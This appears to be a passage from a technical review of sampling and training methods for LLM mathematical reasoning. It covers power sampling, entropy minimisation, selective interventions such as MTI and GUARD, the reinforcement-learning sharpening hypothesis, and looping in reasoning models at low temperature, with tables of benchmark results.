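Two parts of the critique are weaker. Talwar and colleagues say their loss measures how close a model is to the power distribution, but the loss includes an unknown constant, so it can show that the model is getting closer but not how far it has left to go. They also argue that, at high α, the likelihood ratio in the MCMC acceptance rule outweighs the proposal term, so the sampler simply climbs towards likelier text. That is true when the proposals come from the unsharpened model. At Karan and Du's proposal temperature of 1/α, the two terms largely cancel and leave only the sums $Z_t$.

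Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence against the search explanation. They gave best-of-N at least as many tokens as their own sampler, MCMC with entropy cuts. On MATH-500 with the maths model, best-of-N scored 75.7% at temperature 1 and 74.4% at temperature 1/4, while their sampler scored 78.8%. Plain best-of-N therefore doesn't explain the whole gain. But they didn't test the version with resampling, which was the stronger search on MATH-500 for the base model and Phi.

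A looser target gave more consistent gains in training. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own answers, giving more weight to those the power distribution favours. They prevented the worst failures by adding a loss term that keeps each token's probabilities close to those at temperature 1/α, and by correcting the weights to remove the advantage of stopping early.

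With a single answer per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training scored 2.4 points higher on MATH-500 than the published result for power sampling with 64 candidates. A DeepSeek model already trained on verified rewards gained 4.4 points, although lowering its temperature did not improve its score. These tests used 200 problems, and the standard error of a difference is about 2.9 points.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also estimated how much sharpening the models had learned. The fitted exponents ranged from 1.19 to 2.02, well below the target's α of 4. This is consistent with Talwar and colleagues' conclusion that the gain doesn't come from matching the target faithfully. It also shows that favouring likely whole answers can be a useful training signal when no correct answers are provided.

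### Does reinforcement learning mainly sharpen?

Karan and Du designed power sampling to test the sharpening hypothesis. This is the popular idea that reinforcement learning with correct answers as the reward adds few new abilities and mainly concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already write. In support, they cite studies in which base models caught up with or overtook their trained versions when both had many attempts at each problem. In their own tests, answers from a model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, were also concentrated among those most likely under the base model.

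Sharpening without changing the weights assumes both that the base model can produce good solutions and that its own probabilities are enough to pick them out. If a good solution is possible but not especially likely, a method that rewards correct answers can find it, but sharpening can't.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the stronger claim by running Karan and Du's sampler on three base models and comparing the results with those from versions of the same models that they had trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the MATH-500 gap between token-level sampling and the trained model was closed by power sampling. The Qwen2.5 rows come from Karan and Du, who sampled tokens at temperature 1/4, and the other rows come from Zhang, Lu and colleagues, who used 0.6.

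| Model | Token-level sampling (%) | Power sampling (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 | 27% |

Power sampling improved the newer set of models less than the earlier ones, while reinforcement learning improved them more. The two methods' similar results earlier may therefore be partly due to a weaker training run. The Qwen2.5 models had also probably seen many MATH-500 problems, and searching for likely text could retrieve memorised solutions.

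On harder problems, power sampling did not help consistently. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. On the 60 of those problems from 2024 and 2025, power sampling did no better overall than greedy decoding. It also increased the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. The sampler may have caused part of this failure because it has more trouble converging on long answers, so these results don't rule out gains from a better sampler.

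Zhang, Lu and colleagues then looked for the source of the trained model's advantage. They let the base model write each answer, but used the trained model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the AIME gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, alone recovered 35% of the gain.

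Sharpening each token can't reproduce these replacements, because it favours the base model's own top token. With the "Alright" opening alone, the base model scored 13.2%. Using its own top token at the later points of disagreement raised the score to 14.7%, while using the trained model's token raised it to 18.4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing a different token.

These results support a limited version of the sharpening hypothesis. The base model can write nearly all of a successful solution, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to teach most of the reasoning. But the trained model makes some decisions that the base model's probabilities don't favour, and the samplers tested so far recover only part of the improvement from training.

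Whether a weight-free method matches a trained model therefore depends on how that model was trained. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy cuts, Power-SMC and self-consistency all scored about 79%, similar to GRPO's 78.5%, but they used many times the computation per answer. All three also beat the 67% to 71% that Agarwal and colleagues reached by training the same model to minimise entropy, though the prompts differed. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best weight-free score was 80.2%, compared with the 89.3% that Zhang, Lu and colleagues reached with reinforcement learning.

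## When is a model's confidence a poor guide?

Sharpening a model's probabilities, over single tokens or whole answers, helps only where they favour correct answers. Models appear to be less certain when they are wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, compared right and wrong solutions to AIME 2024 problems and found much lower entropy in the right ones. A small share of very uncertain tokens accounted for most of the difference.

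Length may explain part of that gap. Yang and colleagues add up the entropy of every token in a solution, so a longer solution gets a higher total even if its average entropy per token is the same. Wrong solutions tend to be longer, as Zhu and colleagues found in the failure analysis that led to GUARD, their method for revising uncertain steps.

Zhu and colleagues collected answers to AMC and AIME problems from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They split each answer at its blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each segment was valid, and people checked its judgements. Entropy spiked at the segment where a solution first went wrong, and invalid segments had higher entropy on average than valid ones. These figures are averages per token, so segment length can't explain them.

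Over 85% of first errors came in the first 30% of the answer. Zhu and colleagues measure position relative to the answer's final length, which can make errors look earlier than they were because the model keeps writing after a mistake. For example, if an error comes halfway through what should have been a 3,000-token solution and the model continues to 10,000 tokens, the error counts as falling at the 15% mark.

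### More certain and less correct

A spike in entropy can mark a point where a solution may go wrong, but it doesn't identify the right continuation. Suppose a model can continue in three ways, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and only the second leads to the right answer. At a temperature of 1/4, the probability of the first rises to 71% and that of the second falls to 26%. Greedy decoding never picks the second. EM-INF also shifts probability towards the first, since it never changes which token is most likely.

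Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model could still have solved problems it got wrong. They went back to the last valid segment before the first error and sampled several new continuations. In more than 20% of failed attempts, at least one continuation reached the correct answer.

Whether sharpening would have corrected those attempts depends on how the original error arose. A lower temperature would have made the error rarer if the model had sampled an unlikely token, but more common if the error was the model's most likely token. Zhu and colleagues ran their main experiments at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. If the analysed answers came from the same setting, EM-INF could not have changed any of them.

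*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a reasoning step can make a model more certain of its final answer without making the right answer more likely. For example, a step might change the probabilities of three possible answers from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. Entropy falls from 1.08 to 0.69 nats, but if the first answer is correct, its probability has halved.

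To find out how often certainty and correctness move together, they stopped 16 models at several points in each solution and sampled continuations from there. They used these samples to estimate the entropy of the final answer and the probability of the correct one at each point, then calculated a correlation that is positive when the correct answer becomes more likely as the model becomes more certain. The table gives some of the averages for GSM8K and for the algebra part of MATH.

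| Model | GSM8K | MATH algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 0.68 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruct | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruct | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled-7B | 0.80 | −0.77 |

The link between a model's confidence and its correctness was usually stronger after instruct training and weaker on harder problems. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues conclude that pretraining alone doesn't reliably produce this link, although the Qwen2.5 base models are clear exceptions on GSM8K.

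Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute the negative values on MATH to problems that are too hard for the model. That is a poor explanation for the DeepSeek model, since Zhu and colleagues measured what appears to be the same model at 87.5% on MATH-500. A length limit may be the cause. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues count every unreadable output as the same "null" answer, so a model whose continuations kept getting cut off before they reached an answer would look increasingly certain of a wrong one.

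On both tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's certainty tracked correctness at least as well as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's. This fits poorly with Agarwal and colleagues' suggestion that entropy training did so little for the Llama model because its confidence is unreliable. However, the correlation concerns certainty about the final answer, while EM-FT and the token-level form of EM-RL act on the entropy of every generated token.

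All of these results are correlations. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues leave open whether changing a model's entropy reliably changes how often it is right.

### Every token or only the uncertain ones?

Yang and colleagues designed Minimal Test-Time Intervention (MTI) to change the model's choice at uncertain tokens instead of reinforcing it. When entropy exceeds a threshold, the program computes a second set of probabilities with the words "OUTPUT ERROR" temporarily added to the text. It then favours tokens that are likelier without those words than with them:

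$$\log \hat p = 1.5 \log p - 0.5 \log p_{\text{error}}$$

Suppose token A has a probability of 0.45 and token B 0.40, and the added words change these to 0.60 and 0.20. B's adjusted score is then about 1.45 times A's, so B replaces A as the top token, which no change in temperature could achieve.

The table gives AIME 2024 scores averaged over eight runs at a temperature of 0.6. The selective version uses a threshold of 1.0 for every model, which avoids picking each model's best result.

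| Model | No intervention (%) | Every token (%) | Uncertain tokens only (%) | Share of tokens adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 54.2 | 48.3 | 62.9 | 21.1% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 71.3 | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.3 | 75.4 | 81.7 | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.6 | 72.9 | 82.9 | 9.0% |

Adjusting only selected tokens gave the best score on all five models, while adjusting every token lowered the score on four. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, the score was 73.8% without adjustment. Adjusting only tokens with entropy above 1.5 raised it to 78.3%, while adjusting only the other tokens lowered it from 73.8% to 71.7%.

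The individual gains are uncertain even with eight runs. With a threshold of 2.0, the program adjusted only one in 10,000 of Ling-mini-2.0's tokens, yet the score rose by five points. A few well-placed changes could have caused this, but chance seems more likely. The Qwen3 models gained less, two to three points. The agreement across all five models is better evidence than any single score.

As with Spectral Logit Sculpting, this is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that sharpening low-entropy tokens helps, because MTI can change the model's top choice even when the model is confident, while lowering the temperature can't.

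GUARD also acts only at uncertain points, where it compares three short continuations and keeps the one with the lowest entropy. Low entropy therefore helps it choose between continuations designed to differ, whereas EM-INF only raises the probability of the option that is already most likely.

Across eight tests, GUARD raised the average score from 36.2% to 45.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, from 51.3% to 59.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version, and from 61.8% to 71.3% for the larger QwQ-32B. But GUARD does more than revise uncertain steps. Once a model has used 80% of its 10,000-token limit, GUARD stops branching. If the model is then about to write "Wait", GUARD ends the reasoning and makes the model answer.

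Without that cut-off, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.0%, losing 6.8 of the 8.5 points gained. Removing any one of the three continuations lowered the score by 2.7 to 5.5 points. These losses add up to more than the total gain, so the parts depend on each other. Still, much of GUARD's advantage seems to come from finishing an answer within a tight limit.

The comparison with majority voting is also doubtful. GUARD beat a vote among four answers by 6.4 points on the same model, but Zhu and colleagues state that they used a temperature of 0 for all their experiments. At that setting the four answers would be nearly identical, so voting would make little difference.

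EM-INF and Zhu and colleagues' method both leave confident tokens alone. Zhu and colleagues describe EM-INF as global and their own method as selective, but EM-INF has a threshold that switches it off when entropy is already low. The methods differ mainly in what they do at an uncertain token. Neither paper compares lowering entropy everywhere with lowering it only at uncertain tokens, so their results don't show that a more selective EM-INF would work better.

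### Predicting one person's values

Confidence may be a worse guide when the right answer depends on the person. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with a task in which the model reads statements about someone's values and predicts whether that person would agree with a new one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.9% on its own, 66.0% with either EM-FT or token-level EM-RL, and 66.3% with sequence-level EM-RL. They did not report a score for EM-INF on this task.

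The model's confidence may reflect broad values learned in pretraining, which don't fit every individual. If the only information a model has is that 65% of people agree with a statement, its best prediction for everyone is "agree", which is right 65% of the time. More confidence in that prediction doesn't make it right for the other 35%.

The explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. Entropy training often does little for instruct models even in mathematics, where Gao and colleagues measured a gain of only 0.6 points for this same model. Agarwal and colleagues also give no score for a model trained on labelled examples of the values task, so it isn't clear how much any training could have helped.

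### What less variety costs

Lowering entropy makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. This matters little to someone who wants one answer, but it can be a disadvantage for someone who draws many and can check them. The usual measure of performance in the second case is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

Suppose each of two problems has one right answer and one wrong answer, both a single token long. The table shows the effect of lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/4.

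| | Right on one attempt, T = 1 | Right on one attempt, T = 1/4 | Right at least once in 16, T = 1 | Right at least once in 16, T = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 60% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Problem 2 | 20% | 0.4% | 97% | 6% |
| Average | 40% | 42% | 99% | 53% |

The single-attempt score rises slightly, while the score for 16 attempts falls by almost half. EM-INF's main results are based on only one answer per problem, so they can't show such a loss.

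The loss matters most where a program can check whether an answer is correct, for example by running tests on generated code. It also matters in reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, because a model can't learn from a correct answer it never produces. Majority voting would get the second problem wrong at either temperature, but it still needs varied answers. The benefit of combining it with EM-INF shrinks as the number of answers grows.

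More entropy isn't always better. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several ways of using entropy to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Rewarding high entropy alone did not improve the model. The paper's own method, SENT, reached an average pass@k of 68.57%, 3.26 points above the next best method. These results come from training, so they are only indirect evidence about methods that leave the weights unchanged.

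### Long-reasoning models and loops

The published EM-INF tests used instruct models, which write fairly short solutions. Reasoning models write much longer ones, and at low temperatures they often get stuck repeating themselves. Pipis, Garg and colleagues measured this in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), using the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. They counted an answer as looping if a sequence of 30 words or symbols appeared at least 20 times.

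With greedy decoding, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B looped in 76% of its answers. The 7B and 32B versions looped in 49% and 37%, and QwQ-32B in only 4%. Loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures. Some related instruct models hardly looped, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models used to test EM-INF, was not among them.

Many of these reasoning models learned by imitating text from a larger teacher model. Pipis and colleagues illustrate one cause of loops with a teacher that makes progress 70% of the time and restarts 30% of the time. If the student model can't tell which of five possible next steps is right, it splits the 70% evenly among them, 14% each. Restarting is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding restarts every time.

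A small model was trained on path-finding puzzles built with these proportions. With greedy decoding, it solved 5.5% of them, although guessing would have solved 20%.

In another version, all five paths were equally good to try first. The model still learned slight, accidental preferences and kept them each time it returned to the choice. Greedy decoding therefore repeatedly went down the same wrong paths and solved 44% of the puzzles, compared with about 99% at the higher temperatures tested. Adaptive temperature would reinforce such preferences because it sharpens near-ties most strongly.

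Low entropy is also a poor sign of correctness when a model is stuck in a loop. As the model repeats a passage, it assigns more and more probability to continuing the repetition, so entropy is low even though the solution makes no progress. EM-INF would not adjust such text, because the entropy would already be below its threshold. GUARD keeps the lowest-entropy continuation, so it could even favour a repetition, which may be one reason it needs a cut-off.

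Raising the temperature only partly compensates for the underlying weakness. Pipis and colleagues took a passage where the small OpenThinker3-1.5B was about to loop and sampled 50 continuations from that model and 50 from its teacher, QwQ-32B. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5 found a key insight in 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. At a temperature of 1, it found the insight in 8 of the student's and 32 of the teacher's.

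Greedy decoding can be a misleading baseline for reasoning models because it can produce loops. DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 29.3% on GPQA with greedy decoding, little better than guessing among four options, which Yang and colleagues attribute to repetition. MTI raised the score to 51.5%, but any change that broke the loops, including ordinary sampling at a higher temperature, might have produced some of that gain.

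Developers' advice is consistent with this. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) says that temperatures between 0.6 and 1 are usually recommended for reasoning models. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* adds that the risk is greatest in complex mathematics and reasoning, and that earlier models often benefited from a different temperature. Neither guide gives measurements. According to a post on Vincent Schmalbach's website, two later models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore any temperature that a developer sets.

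Most of the models that Pipis and colleagues tested also looped more often on hard problems. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the harder AIME problems and 13% to the easier ones. Agarwal and colleagues recommend EM-INF mainly for tasks where the model is very uncertain. For a reasoning model, those may be the tasks where favoring the top-ranked token is most likely to cause a loop.
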